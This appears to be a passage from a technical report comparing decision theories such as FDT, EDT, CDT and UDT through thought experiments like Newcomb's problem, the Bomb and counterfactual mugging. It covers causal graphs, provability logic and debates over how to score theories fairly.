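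Updateless EDT avoids this difficulty because it only needs correlations between rules and payoffs. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to differ only on problems that philosophers consider poorly defined.

The smoking lesion is one of those problems, and its result depends heavily on the arrows in the graph. In an imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

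If we rename "two-boxing" as "smoking" and "box B is full" as "no cancer", an EDT agent can use the same probabilities as in Newcomb's problem, and a CDT agent can use the same graph. EDT therefore takes one box and refuses to smoke, while CDT takes two boxes and smokes. FDT takes one box and smokes, because Yudkowsky and Soares draw an arrow from the agent's procedure to the prediction but not to the cancer. This is sensible, since a predictor models the agent's reasoning and a lesion doesn't. But that difference comes from the story, because the correlations are the same in both problems.

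They still recommend abandoning the smoking lesion problem. It requires the agent to be unsure of her own desires. Also, if everyone in the population followed EDT, nobody would smoke and the correlation would disappear.

### Which computations are the same?

Drawing a logical graph requires deciding which physical processes compute the same function. The philosopher William MacAskill objects in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that there may be no fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that gives the same outputs as ours, except that it adds a minus sign when ours shows none and omits it when ours shows one. Whether the two run the same algorithm seems to depend on what the minus sign means in the foreign country, and nothing inside the machine determines that.

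Some defenders of FDT reply that they already need facts about which algorithm a process runs, for example to hold that a mind is a kind of computation. I think they can also reply more directly that an agent who knows how the foreign calculator works can predict its display from ours by reversing the sign, so she can draw the arrow without deciding whether the two calculators run "the same" algorithm.

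Partial similarity is harder to handle. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* asks whether changing one's own algorithm would also change that of a brother, an almost exact copy, or the next version of the same AI model. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent has complete "logical control" over exact copies, which falls off sharply as the resemblance weakens. To use this idea in a graph, we would have to specify how much control remains at each degree of resemblance.

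Two testers who agree on every observed frequency can get opposite verdicts from FDT if only one of them draws an arrow from the agent's procedure to a near-copy's choice. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose the near-copy makes the same choice as the agent with probability r. If we draw the arrow, cooperating is worth 2r and defecting is worth 3 − 2r, so FDT cooperates if r is above 3/4. If we treat the resemblance as only a correlation and leave out the arrow, FDT defects even when r is 0.99.

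### Giving logical counterfactuals a meaning

Even for exact copies, the agent has to imagine her procedure producing an output it can't produce. Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, treat all implementations of a function as having the same output for logical reasons, even in imagined cases where that output differs from the actual one. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible premise a counterpossible. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, says FDT's main challenges include its counterintuitive verdicts and its need for a theory of counterpossibles.

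Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also needs to answer only a few kinds of questions, such as how a predictor's prediction would change. That makes the task look more manageable, but an agent who has worked out her own output is in a worse position than a mathematician who doesn't know whether a conjecture is true.

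Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the agent can't avoid this problem by imagining that she uses a different decision procedure, even though a different procedure really can have a different output. The predictor has modelled her actual procedure, so she must also imagine the predictor treating that procedure as if it behaved like the replacement. She is then imagining a false output for her actual procedure again.

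Chris_Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, tries to make replacement work by having the agent forget something. If f is her procedure and it outputs a, we find a similar procedure f′ that outputs b, then put f′ in place of f everywhere the two are linked. The result is a consistent world that contains a slightly different agent. In the transparent problem with a perfect predictor, the agent forgets both her decision and the fact that box B is full. Two consistent worlds remain:

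- She takes one box, having seen a full one, and gets $1,000,000.
- She takes both boxes, having seen an empty one, and gets $1,000.

The same method works for the choice between the $5 and $10 notes. The agent forgets that she maximizes utility, so she has no grounds for ruling out either note. Chris_Leong regards the chicken rule as a trick for making the agent act as though she had forgotten this.

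How much she should forget is less clear. Suppose that after one-boxing she will choose between $1,000 and $2,000, and after two-boxing between nothing and $10,000,000. If she forgets everything about how she decides, she can't tell what either choice of boxes is worth, because she might later choose nothing over the $10,000,000. Chris_Leong suggests that she compare policies covering all three choices. The proposal still doesn't specify how similar f′ must be to f, or which processes are linked to f, so it defines the counterfactual only after someone has solved the problem of the near-copies.

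### A prior over programs instead

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, try to reproduce FDT's cooperation with copies without logical counterfactuals. Their agent is uncertain which "universe" it inhabits, where a universe is a program that generates both the agent's actions and everything it perceives. To evaluate an action, the agent rules out the universes in which it wouldn't take that action and looks at the rewards in those that remain, so it doesn't have to imagine its actual program doing something impossible.

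For a simple version of the agent in deterministic universes, the value of action a after history h is

Q(h, a) = Σ w(λ | h, a) × Q(λ, h, a), summed over universes λ

where w is the probability of a universe given the history and the action, and Q(λ, h, a) is the future reward in that universe.

Suppose the agent is playing the Prisoner's Dilemma above and gives probability 0.45 to a universe where both players cooperate, 0.45 to one where both defect, and 0.05 to each of the mixed cases. The other player then makes the same choice as the agent with probability 0.9, so cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2. If the agent instead gave each of the four universes probability 0.25, cooperating would be worth 1 and defecting 2.

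Meulemans and colleagues measure the connection between an agent's policy π and its environment ν by

S = log [w(π, ν) / (w(π) × w(ν))]

which is zero if the prior treats them as independent. Their prior favours universes with short programs. If a policy takes 100 bits to describe and an environment containing a copy also takes 100 on its own, the two together might take only 105, because the joint program can reuse the policy. That gives S a value of roughly 95 bits, up to a constant. They prove that every prior of this kind connects some policies and environments, and that the connection can be arbitrarily strong.

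Programs that share code are automatically related, so the tester no longer has to say which computations are the same. But S depends on the language in which we measure program length, so some of the judgment the modeller used in drawing the arrows now goes into choosing the prior. The theorem also doesn't show that the prior will connect a particular agent to a particular near-copy strongly enough for them to cooperate.

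The agent follows a form of EDT that conditions on both its history and its action. I therefore expect it to cooperate with its copy, but also to take both boxes when it sees that box B is full and to pay the sender of the termite letter. It reproduces the FDT behavior that comes from logical dependence, but not from being updateless.

It also has EDT's sensitivity to the agent's beliefs about itself. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a choice between $1 and $100, in which a cosmic ray very occasionally reverses the agent's choice. If this happens, she has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. An EDT agent who almost always takes the $1 regards taking the $100 as evidence of a cosmic ray, so she values it at −$900 and keeps taking the $1. Meulemans and colleagues prove a broader result for their agent. For any deterministic policy and environment, there are beliefs that make that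 policy the agent's best response, because it regards any departure as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. The agent never discovers that this is wrong because it never departs from the policy.

The ideal agent is also incomputable, and such agents are guaranteed to predict each other consistently only if they all use the same oracle. Meulemans and colleagues leave open how well the results would hold for a practical approximation.

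### What graphs and proofs leave to the tester

Graphs and provability logic require the tester to make different decisions:

| Part of the problem | Causal graph | Provability logic |
|---|---|---|
| What depends on the agent's choice | The tester draws every arrow | The tester writes the equations, and PA derives what it can from them |
| Copies of the agent | The tester identifies them | PA may be able to prove that two programs always agree |
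| Accuracy of a prediction | Any probability | Always right with A, or limited by what is provable with □A |
| How the predictor reaches its answer | Usually left out | Part of the formula |
| Chance and updating | Explicit in the probabilities and the conditioning | Contained in the ranking of outcomes |

These differences affect the verdict in Agent Simulates Predictor. If a tester draws an arrow from the agent's rule to the prediction, FDT takes one box however much computing power the agent has. In the formal version where only Omega's search is limited, the agent takes both boxes. A tester who draws the arrow assumes that the agent will treat the prediction as depending on her choice, whereas the formal version tests whether a proof-searching agent would discover that dependence.

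Counterfactual mugging has the opposite difficulty. On a graph, the agent's formula shows whether it conditions on tails. In GL, the tester makes that choice when ranking the outcomes, so the disagreement about updating never appears in the agent's rule.

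## Choosing the standard by which theories are scored

We can use causal graphs and provability logic to work out what each theory does in a problem. To say which theory did better, we also need a score, and the commonly used scores give different answers.

### What to score, and when

Parfit's hitchhiker shows how much depends on when we do the scoring. With the same payoffs and the same 99% accurate driver as before, the agent can expect:

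| When we score | Policy or plan of paying | Policy or plan of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Before the driver reads her | $989,010 | $10,000 |
| In the car, after he has agreed to take her | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |
| In the city | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |

Defenders of FDT cite the top row and defenders of CDT cite the bottom one. Counterfactual mugging has the same reversal.

We also have to decide whether to score acts, policies or commitments. We score an act in the situation the agent is in. We score a policy across every situation it covers, and defenders of FDT let even a prediction made long ago vary with the policy. A commitment is something the agent does at a particular time, so a causal score counts only the effects of making it then. In retro blackmail, for example, a policy of refusing scores well, but a commitment to refuse comes too late to influence the researcher.

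In the comments on *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz accepts that purely selfish FDT agents often do better than purely selfish CDT agents on average across a population. But he prefers to ask which theory gets better results over a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. Selfish CDT agents generally do better on that test. He admits he can't prove that his test is better.

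### Replacing the agent or changing its output

To say that an agent could have done better, we have to compare it with something. We can put a different agent in its place, or we can imagine that the same agent gave a different output.

These comparisons give opposite judgements in modal UDT's evil problem, where modal UDT presses left and only agents that do otherwise get the prize:

| Comparison | What changes | Payoff for pressing right |
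|---|---|---|
| Replace modal UDT with an agent that always presses right | only the player | the prize |
| Imagine modal UDT itself pressing right | the player, and the modal UDT the problem refers to | nothing |

Modal UDT missed a prize it could have won according to the replacement score, but did as well as it could according to the altered-output score. Someone deciding which machine to send into the problem should use the replacement score, because she can send a different machine. She has more reason to use the altered-output score if she is asking whether modal UDT chose the wrong button.

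The altered-output score needs an account of logical counterfactuals, which are part of what the theories disagree about. If we use PA to define them, the score can count an agent's real mistake as a correct choice, as it does in Fallenstein's problem with the $5 and $10 notes. Sometimes PA doesn't settle the counterfactuals. For example, if pressing the left button wins when PA is consistent and pressing the right button wins otherwise, modal UDT can't prove what it would get from pressing either one.

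Replacement poses a particular difficulty in problems where events happen in order, because the result depends on when we make the swap. Suppose a perfect predictor has filled box B for a one-boxer. If we now replace her with a two-boxer, he gets $1,000 more than she would have, but if we make the swap before the prediction, he gets $999,000 less.

Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, gives a recipe for building a problem case against any decision theory. This could be taken to show that every theory is sometimes outperformed. One response is that the theories don't face equivalent problems. Skalse points out that this response also affects how we compare theories in Newcomb's problem. If the losing agent in one of Skalse's cases can complain that its rival had an easier task, a two-boxer facing an empty box can make a similar complaint.

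### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Two-boxers have made that complaint for decades in reply to the best-known argument for one-boxing. The argument is that one-boxers foreseeably end up rich and two-boxers don't, so two-boxers who claim to be rational should explain why they aren't rich. Schwarz notes that this is the only argument for one-boxing that the philosopher Arif Ahmed discusses at length in his book defending EDT.

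Causal decision theorists answer that the one-boxers were offered better options. Take 1,000 agents of each kind and a predictor who is right 99% of the time:

| | Number with box B full | Payoff if full | Payoff if empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 990 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Two-boxers | 10 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

The two-boxers average less only because 990 of them had no million to take. Schwarz adds that a friend who had looked inside the box would advise taking both, whatever she saw. The agent doesn't need to meet this friend to know her advice.

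This reply is good if the score is meant to judge what an agent does with the options she has. But it doesn't explain why we should ignore how she got those options, when the predictor was responding to her being a two-boxer.

Equalizing the opportunities also fails to decide between EDT and CDT, because it removes their disagreement. If half of each group gets a full box, one-boxers average $500,000 and two-boxers average $501,000, but the predictor is then no better than chance, so EDT also recommends taking both boxes. A useful test needs agents who have equal opportunities and still choose differently. The philosopher Ian Wells has tried to construct one in which followers of EDT end up poorer than followers of CDT despite having the same opportunities. Ahmed denies that Wells has succeeded.

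### Blackmail, Procreation and the bomb

Critics of FDT focus on cases where following it leaves the agent clearly worse off. Schwarz imagines someone who can avoid ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer, who predicts very well, but not perfectly, who will pay. Under FDT, she should refuse because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane because she is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

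A commenter replies that an FDT agent will pay if the demand is small enough, given how often the blackmailer makes mistakes. Suppose ruin costs $100,000 and the blackmailer misjudges payers and refusers alike with probability e. Refusing then costs $100,000e on average, and paying costs $1 × (1 − e), so refusing is better only if e is below 1 in 100,001. Against a blackmailer who is right 99% of the time, refusing costs an average of $1,000 and paying costs 99 cents, so an FDT agent pays. Schwarz answers that an FDT agent still refuses at some level of reliability, which is all his objection needs. He is right, but that case is much less common than the phrase "a very good predictor" suggests.

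His other example is Procreation. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he values existing, even miserably. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he probably wouldn't exist, so FDT tells him to have them. Schwarz concludes that FDT agents have much worse lives here than CDT agents.

One commenter objects that the father can't have faced the same choice, because the son's argument is about the son's own existence and the father's existence didn't depend on the son's decision in that way. Schwarz replies that the son only needs reason to believe the choices were the same. Another objection is that the comparison gives the two agents different options. A CDT agent chooses between a good life and a miserable one, while an FDT agent sees a choice between a miserable life and no life. But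 she sees it that way because of her theory, so a critic can reasonably count it against the theory.

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* introduces a more extreme case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs her a little. A long-dead predictor put a bomb in Left if and only if he expected her to take Right, and his error rate was one in a trillion trillion. She can see a bomb in Left, and it will burn her to death if she takes that box.

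FDT tells her to take Left. If Right costs $100, a policy of taking Right loses almost exactly $100, while a policy of taking Left saves the money and kills her with a probability of 10⁻²⁴. Left is the better policy unless avoiding this death is worth more than about $10²⁶ to her. But she has already seen the bomb, and given that observation, Right is obviously better.

Defenders of FDT point out that agents who would take Left almost never see a bomb. MacAskill isn't convinced that we should judge a decision by how the agent does in possible worlds she isn't in. He adds that EDT and CDT could also do well on such a test, depending on which worlds we count. The defenders reply that CDT and EDT agents would often choose to handle future problems with FDT, whereas an FDT agent would keep FDT. This argument has less force once the agent is looking at the bomb, and a similar difficulty arises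 in counterfactual mugging.

### What counts as a fair contest

Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim of FDT's superior performance to problems in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her actual and counterfactual behaviour in that problem. This excludes easy objections, such as the imaginary law discussed in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, under which a government tortures everyone who accepts FDT.

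Schwarz thinks the word "depends" hides the disagreement. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often beat FDT. If it means causal dependence, a defender of CDT will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff also depends on the contents of box B, which the agent can't control. FDT does best only if "depends" is read in a way that already favors it. Extensionality avoids this dispute but doesn't tell us whether to judge the loser by replacing it or by altering its output.

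Schwarz also argues that we could get many of FDT's benefits by changing what a CDT agent wants. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy, she values her copy's payoff as much as her own. Cooperating is then worth 4 if the copy cooperates and 3 if it defects, while defecting is worth 3 and 2 respectively, so she cooperates without using logical counterfactuals. A commenter objects that this confuses goals with strategies, and that we can't compare theories if we may change the agent's goals whenever a theory does badly. That objection is sound for a test of theories, though it might not matter to someone who just wants a cooperative agent.

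### Whether the theories can be compared at all

Decision theory researcher Caspar Oesterheld argues that there is no agreed measure for comparing how well theories perform, even on a single problem. He suspects that choosing a measure is about as hard as choosing a theory, because each plausible measure leads easily to a theory. For example, no theory can outscore EDT if we score acts by their conditional expected value, or CDT if we score them by the expected value of what they cause.

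A simulated tournament wouldn't avoid this problem. We could put followers of each theory in a world of predictors, blackmailers and desert drivers and see who ended up richest, but whoever built the world would decide how often each problem came up. Clifton and a co-author argue more generally that "winning" gives very little guidance about which norms of rationality to accept. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* goes further and denies that there is a well-defined fact about which decision theory is better.

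A separate objection is that FDT doesn't compete directly with CDT and EDT, because it defines the agent differently. CDT and EDT usually treat the agent as one physical person, whereas FDT treats her as a computation that may run in several places. On this view, FDT recommends cooperating with a copy because it counts the two players as one agent, so comparing the winnings of FDT and CDT agents gives no evidence about which theory recommends better decisions.

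The critics illustrate this with a made-up "genetic decision theory", which treats everyone with the same genes as one agent. It recommends that identical twins cooperate, and it scores very well by its own standard, but few people would adopt it for that reason. The natural reply is that the genetic theory makes false predictions, because identical twins often choose differently, while two working copies of a program make the same choice. The critics can accept this reply because it compares the two ideas of an agent by their accuracy rather than their winnings.

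Some comparisons are still useful despite this charge, but it gives testers a reason to vary one thing at a time, for example by comparing CDT with updateful FDT. CDT and FDT differ in both the kind of dependence that counts and whether the agent updates, so comparing them directly doesn't show which difference produced the result.

### Imposing one theory on a whole population

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (June 2026), the statistician Arvid Sjölander imagines a policy-maker who can get everyone in a population to follow one theory, perhaps through education. Sjölander proposes scoring each theory d by E(U(d)), the average utility people would have if everyone followed it.

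Sjölander defines EDT and CDT by population averages. A CDT agent takes the act that would be best on average if everyone took it. He contrasts this with personal decision theory, in which each agent takes the act she expects to be best for herself. Suppose 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% not smoking, and that each person gets 1 for the act that suits her and 0 for the other. The average is 0.6 if everyone follows CDT, because everyone smokes, and 1 if everyone follows personal decision theory.

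Sjölander proves that personal decision theory gets the highest possible score, and that CDT does at least as well as EDT, under two assumptions:

- Agents have correct beliefs about whatever their theory tells them to maximize.
- A theory affects people's utility only through the acts it leads them to choose.

The result depends heavily on the first assumption, which for personal decision theory means that each agent knows exactly what she would get from every act. A CDT agent in this model needs to know only the averages, so personal decision theory wins partly because its followers know more. Sjölander suspects that some authors already have the agent's own utility in mind when they write about CDT, in which case the new theory may be closer to ordinary CDT than its name suggests.

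Newcomb's problem can break the second assumption, because the predictor may respond to the agent's theory. Let Δ be the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing if everyone follows CDT, minus that probability if everyone follows EDT. Compared with EDT's followers, CDT's followers gain $1,000 from the transparent box and lose an average of $1,000,000 × Δ, so CDT scores higher than EDT only if Δ is below 1/1000. Followers of personal decision theory also take both boxes, so it gets the same score as CDT if the predictor finds both theories' followers equally easy to predict.

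Accuracy alone doesn't determine Δ. A predictor who uses only age, sex and education might be very accurate today, but wouldn't notice if a policy-maker converted everyone to EDT. Δ would then be zero and CDT would win by $1,000. A predictor who reads brain activity might notice. If she remained 99% accurate, Δ would be 0.98 and EDT would win by $979,000.

A theory that randomizes can do better than both. Suppose the predictor runs two independent simulations and predicts two-boxing only if both simulations take both boxes. An agent who takes both boxes with probability p gets $1,000p + $1,000,000(1 − p²) on average. The best p is 1/2000, which earns 25 cents more than always taking one box.

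Sjölander's score is explicit and applies equally to every theory, but it isn't neutral between the choices described above, because it scores theories rather than acts and replaces everyone's theory before the predictions are made. A defender of two-boxing can agree that the policy-maker should teach EDT and still think that the people who learn it will leave $1,000 behind for no good reason.

### Starting from cases that could happen

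Neal argued in August 2026 that the debate over Newcomb's problem has failed because people haven't considered the problem in concrete terms. In his scenario, a predictor examines each participant, perhaps measuring her height and head size, and may also know her grades and place of birth. Someone then fills the boxes, and the participant goes to another room with pencil, paper and plenty of time to think. Neal thinks common sense clearly favours taking both boxes, as CDT recommends and EDT doesn't.

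Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts. If such a simulation would be conscious, CDT recommends taking one box, for the same reason as in the version that Cooper and colleagues studied. He therefore concludes that CDT gives the right answer in both kinds of case. He also thinks the Prisoner's Dilemma and voting in a large election resemble an impersonal version of Newcomb's problem. In his view, CDT rightly recommends defecting and not voting, given the usual assumptions about people's motives.

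These cases are better evidence against EDT than against FDT. A predictor who works from grades and birthplace doesn't model the agent's reasoning, so on the graphs that Yudkowsky and Soares draw, FDT would take both boxes, for the same reason that it smokes in the smoking lesion problem. FDT and CDT would also agree on taking one box when the predictor runs a simulation.

Realistic cases don't always favour CDT either. Schwarz developed a puzzle from a commenter on his review into a case about three pilots, who see the same data and decide by majority vote whether to continue or divert. Each is confident that the others will vote as she does unless a cosmic ray has damaged someone's judgement, in which case it would be safer to divert. Her vote matters only if the other two disagree, which suggests that one of them has damaged judgement, so CDT seems to tell her to vote for diverting. All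 three reason this way and divert unnecessarily, while EDT tells them to continue. Schwarz, who defends CDT, found this perplexing and noted that such a case would be relatively easy to set up.

Another commenter thinks it doesn't matter whether thought experiments are realistic, and compares them to the small automatic checks programmers run on their code. Each problem is a program that takes a strategy and returns a score, and a theory passes if its strategy gets the highest score. The commenter thinks a theory that passed every check would also do well in ordinary life. Schwarz replies that someone still has to decide what counts as passing, and that by his standard FDT fails all the examples in his review.

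### Keeping a commitment to one's past self

When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, few of the one-boxers reasoned as EDT does. Many agreed that their argument also supported taking one box when both boxes are transparent, where EDT takes two. They thought committing to one box would make the predictor likely to fill it. Schwarz says it is uncontroversial that someone who can bind herself to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. But by "binding" he means that her later self carries out the plan like an automaton, without making a decision.

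Some people read updateless choice as a general form of this, in which an agent resolves, once and for all, to do whatever it would have been best to have committed to beforehand. She then acts much as an FDT agent would. She pays the driver and takes one box in the transparent problem, without having to believe that her choice changes the past. In Bomb, she takes Left even though she knows it will kill her, because she regards taking Right as a betrayal of her past self. Whether anyone could keep such a resolution is a psychological question.

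This reading narrows the disagreement with CDT, because a CDT agent can approve of making the resolution for its good effects on later predictions. The reading also strengthens the case for paying in counterfactual mugging. The agent never promised to pay Omega, but if she made the general resolution years earlier, it covers Omega's request.

The advice to do what it would have been best to commit to doesn't help an agent who never made the resolution, and it is vague. The best commitment depends on when she is supposed to have made it and on the probabilities she had then. She also needs to know what her commitment would have influenced, so CDT and FDT can disagree about an old copy of her code. And if she is still free to break the resolution once she sees the bomb, a causal decision theorist will tell her to break it.

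## Extending the modal framework so that rival theories compete on equal terms

In Fallenstein's definitions, a decision theory takes a ranked list of outcome sentences and returns an action. The tester decides beforehand whether the ranking includes branches the agent can rule out, and leaves out what causes what. But updateful and updateless theories differ over whether those branches should count, and CDT and its rivals differ over the role of causation. A fairer test would give every theory the same fuller description of the problem and let each theory use only the parts relevant to it.

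### A sentence for every observation

The basic framework has a sentence for each action but does not represent what the agent observes. Slepnev's driver shows how to add observations, with one sentence for what he does on heads and another for what he does on tails. In general, we need a sentence for each observation-action pair. Demski's *Understanding Trust* uses an equivalent convention in which each action is available after only one observation. "Pay after heads" and "pay after tails" are then different actions, and a policy picks one action for each observation.

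This lets us compare agents that choose one action at a time (UDT 1.0) with agents that choose whole policies (UDT 1.1). The LessWrong page *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example in which someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers her a choice of $10 or $20. He also simulates what she would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pays her nothing if the two choices differ. According to the page, UDT 1.0 may take the $10, depending on its prior, while UDT 1.1 always takes the $20.

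By this report's calculation, a modal version of UDT 1.0 takes the $20 as well. Its equations for heads and tails are the same except that the observations are swapped. Fixed points are unique, so PA can prove that the agent gives the same answer to both, and therefore that choosing $20 gets $20. The same symmetry makes UDT 1.0 fail in Dai's problem, where two copies have to give different answers and PA proves that they don't. A modal UDT 1.1 wins in both problems because it searches over pairs of answers.

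Slepnev carried out this extension for an updateless driver. There seems to be no published updateful agent in the same form.

### Chance and the prior

GL has no probabilities. Slepnev didn't need them because the driver's four coin pairs are equally likely, so he only had to count how many get the driver home. When probabilities or payoffs differ, we can rank the joint outcomes by expected value. Demski suggests this in a comment on cousin_it's post, but expects it to become unrealistic in complicated problems, where nobody can calculate the expected values exactly. The list of joint outcomes also grows quickly, reaching 1,024 combinations with ten yes-or-no outcome sentences.

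Adding chance also lets us include fallible predictors, which previously required a causal graph. In counterfactual mugging, we can split the heads branch in two. With probability 99%, the agent gets the prize if and only if she would pay, and with probability 1%, she gets it if and only if she wouldn't. Paying is then worth $4,900 and refusing is worth $50.

For a fair comparison, the tester should supply the branches, their probabilities and the payoffs, and leave the ranking to each theory. An updateful theory first assigns probability zero to the branches that the agent's observation rules out, while an updateless theory keeps the original probabilities. In both, outcomes appear only inside box operators, so the fixed-point theorem still guarantees a unique result.

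### Counterfactual mugging again

The following version of counterfactual mugging, which is original to this report, also gives the agent a choice after heads. She may then give Omega $100 and get nothing in return. This lets us check that an agent who pays after tails isn't just giving money away whatever she sees.

Let A1 be true if she makes the gift after heads, and A2 if she pays after tails. Let H be true if she gets the $10,000 on heads, G if she loses $100 on heads, and T if she loses $100 on tails. Omega predicts perfectly, so

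H ↔ A2

G ↔ A1

T ↔ A2

Both agents receive these equations, the payoffs, a probability of 1/2 for each side of the coin, and the fact that they will see how it landed. Both search the outcomes from best to worst and test keeping the money before handing it over.

The updateless agent searches over all four policies. To value a joint outcome, she counts $5,000 if H is true and subtracts $50 for each of G and T that is true. The best conceivable outcome is the prize with no losses, worth $5,000. The equations rule this out, so the search continues, as it did in Newcomb's problem. The next-best value is $4,950, for the prize and one loss. The prize requires her to pay after tails, so she must keep her money after heads. PA proves that this policy gives her $4,950, and she adopts it.

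The updateful agent chooses separately after each observation. After tails, only $100 is at stake, and PA immediately proves that she doesn't lose it if she refuses. So she refuses. After heads, she would like the $10,000, but PA proves that she refuses after tails and so gets no prize. Giving would leave her with −$100 and keeping her money leaves her with $0, so she keeps it.

| Agent | After heads | After tails | Average before the toss |
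|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful | keeps her money, gets $0 | refuses, gets $0 | $0 |
| Updateless | keeps her money, gets $10,000 | pays, loses $100 | $4,950 |

The actions are the same if both agents test handing over money first, although PA can then no longer prove that the updateful agent refuses after tails.

In the earlier translation, the tester made the agent refuse by leaving the heads branch out of the ranking. Here both agents have the same information, and the updateful agent refuses because her own rule discards that branch. This makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show which agent is right, because the last column scores the agents before the toss.

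An agent can also update on tails and still pay, if she continues to count the heads branch when she decides. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an update rule from infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which an agent has a set of hypotheses and judges each option by the worst of them. When an observation rules out a branch, the agent adds the value she expected from it, as a fixed amount, to the value of what remains. Suppose we apply this rule to the mugging and calculate the fixed amount separately for each policy. After tails, paying is worth $5,000 from the heads branch minus $50 from the tails branch, or $4,950 again, and refusing is worth $0.

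### Causal structure

CDT can't be written as a decision theory in Fallenstein's sense. In one variant of Newcomb's problem, an assistant watches the agent choose, then puts $1,000,000 in box B if the agent has left box A behind. In both the original and the variant, the agent gets the $1,000 if and only if it takes both boxes, and the $1,000,000 if and only if it takes one. The outcome formulas are identical, so a theory that receives only those formulas must act the same way in both problems, but CDT takes both boxes in the original and only box B in the variant.

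To include CDT, the tester must also supply the intermediate sentences, such as P for the prediction, and say which are settled before the agent acts. A modal CDT agent could then evaluate an action by substituting it only into the equations for later events. In Newcomb's problem, these are B1 ↔ ¬A and B2 ↔ P. Taking both boxes adds $1,000 whether P is true or false, so the agent takes both, and PA can prove that it does.

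This CDT agent gets $1,000 whether the predictor's equation is P ↔ A or P ↔ □A. With P ↔ □A, modal UDT using PA and testing one-boxing first takes its default action and gets either $1,000 or nothing, depending on which action that is. A tester who compared the two theories only on this version would conclude that CDT does at least as well as modal UDT.

With this extension, it matters how we write the equations. GL proves P ↔ A in the ordinary version, so replacing B2 ↔ P with B2 ↔ A makes no difference to modal UDT. But this replacement would make modal CDT take one box, because the box's contents would no longer depend on an earlier event. The tester's list of earlier events therefore serves the same purpose as the arrows in a causal graph, and people can dispute it for the same reasons. CDT also needs a probability for P whenever the best action depends on P, and PA doesn't provide one.

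The order of events affects CDT in counterfactual mugging too. A CDT agent who can commit to paying before she sees the coin does so only if Omega hasn't yet scanned her. *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that an EDT agent commits in either case, as long as she believes her choice is correlated with the simulation. To reproduce this in GL, we need a sentence for what the scan contains and a record of whether the scan came before the commitment.

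Nobody seems to have published a modal CDT. Soares and Fallenstein discuss causal graphs and proof search as separate attempts to formalize reasoning about logically impossible actions, which leaves CDT and modal UDT in different formalisms.

### Equal reasoning power

The optimality theorem lets us choose modal UDT's extra axiom after seeing the problem. That is reasonable in a theorem about what the search can achieve, but in a contest it would give modal UDT an unfair advantage over a rival whose axioms were already fixed. The tester should give every contestant the same axioms and choose them before choosing the problems. Otherwise a win may show only that the winner could prove more. The tester should also include an evil problem for every contestant or for none.

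Equal axioms aren't enough for a fair comparison between programs that have to finish their calculations. Such a program might search only for proofs of up to N symbols, which changes the logic in two ways.

PA can still prove what a limited search finds by tracing the search to the end, but this proof may be enormous, since 50 symbols give about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100. A predictor with a limit similar to the agent's usually can't trace the whole search and needs a shorter argument.

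The rules of GL also no longer hold exactly. If X and X → Y each have a proof of N symbols, the combined proof of Y has about 2N symbols, which may exceed the limit. A version of Löb's theorem still holds, but we have to keep track of proof lengths, so the tables of levels no longer give the answer automatically. Easwaran, Soares and Fallenstein's optimality result shows that the extension is workable for UDT, though a fair contest would have to give its rivals the same limit. The tester should also state the predictor's limit, because it can determine whether the agent gets the million.

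In the same comment on the post by cousin_it, Demski suggests a simpler agent for limited searches. It tries to prove lower bounds on the expected value of each action, then takes the action with the highest bound it has proved. It doesn't need a finite list of outcomes, but it undervalues actions whose value is hard to prove. Suppose one option pays $1 if a very distant binary digit of pi is 1 and nothing otherwise, and another pays 40 cents for certain. The agent can prove only that the bet on the digit is worth at least $0, so it takes the 40 cents, although most people would value the bet at 50 cents.

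### Probabilities instead of proofs

To handle the bet on pi sensibly, an agent needs probabilities for mathematical statements it hasn't proved. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, such as that of PA, and revises these probabilities as it calculates. The algorithm works like a market in which traders bet on statements and the prices serve as probabilities. If nobody can predict the late decimal digits of pi, the algorithm learns to give each possible value a probability of about 10%. An agent can then replace "PA proves that this action leads to this outcome" with the expected payoff conditional on the action.

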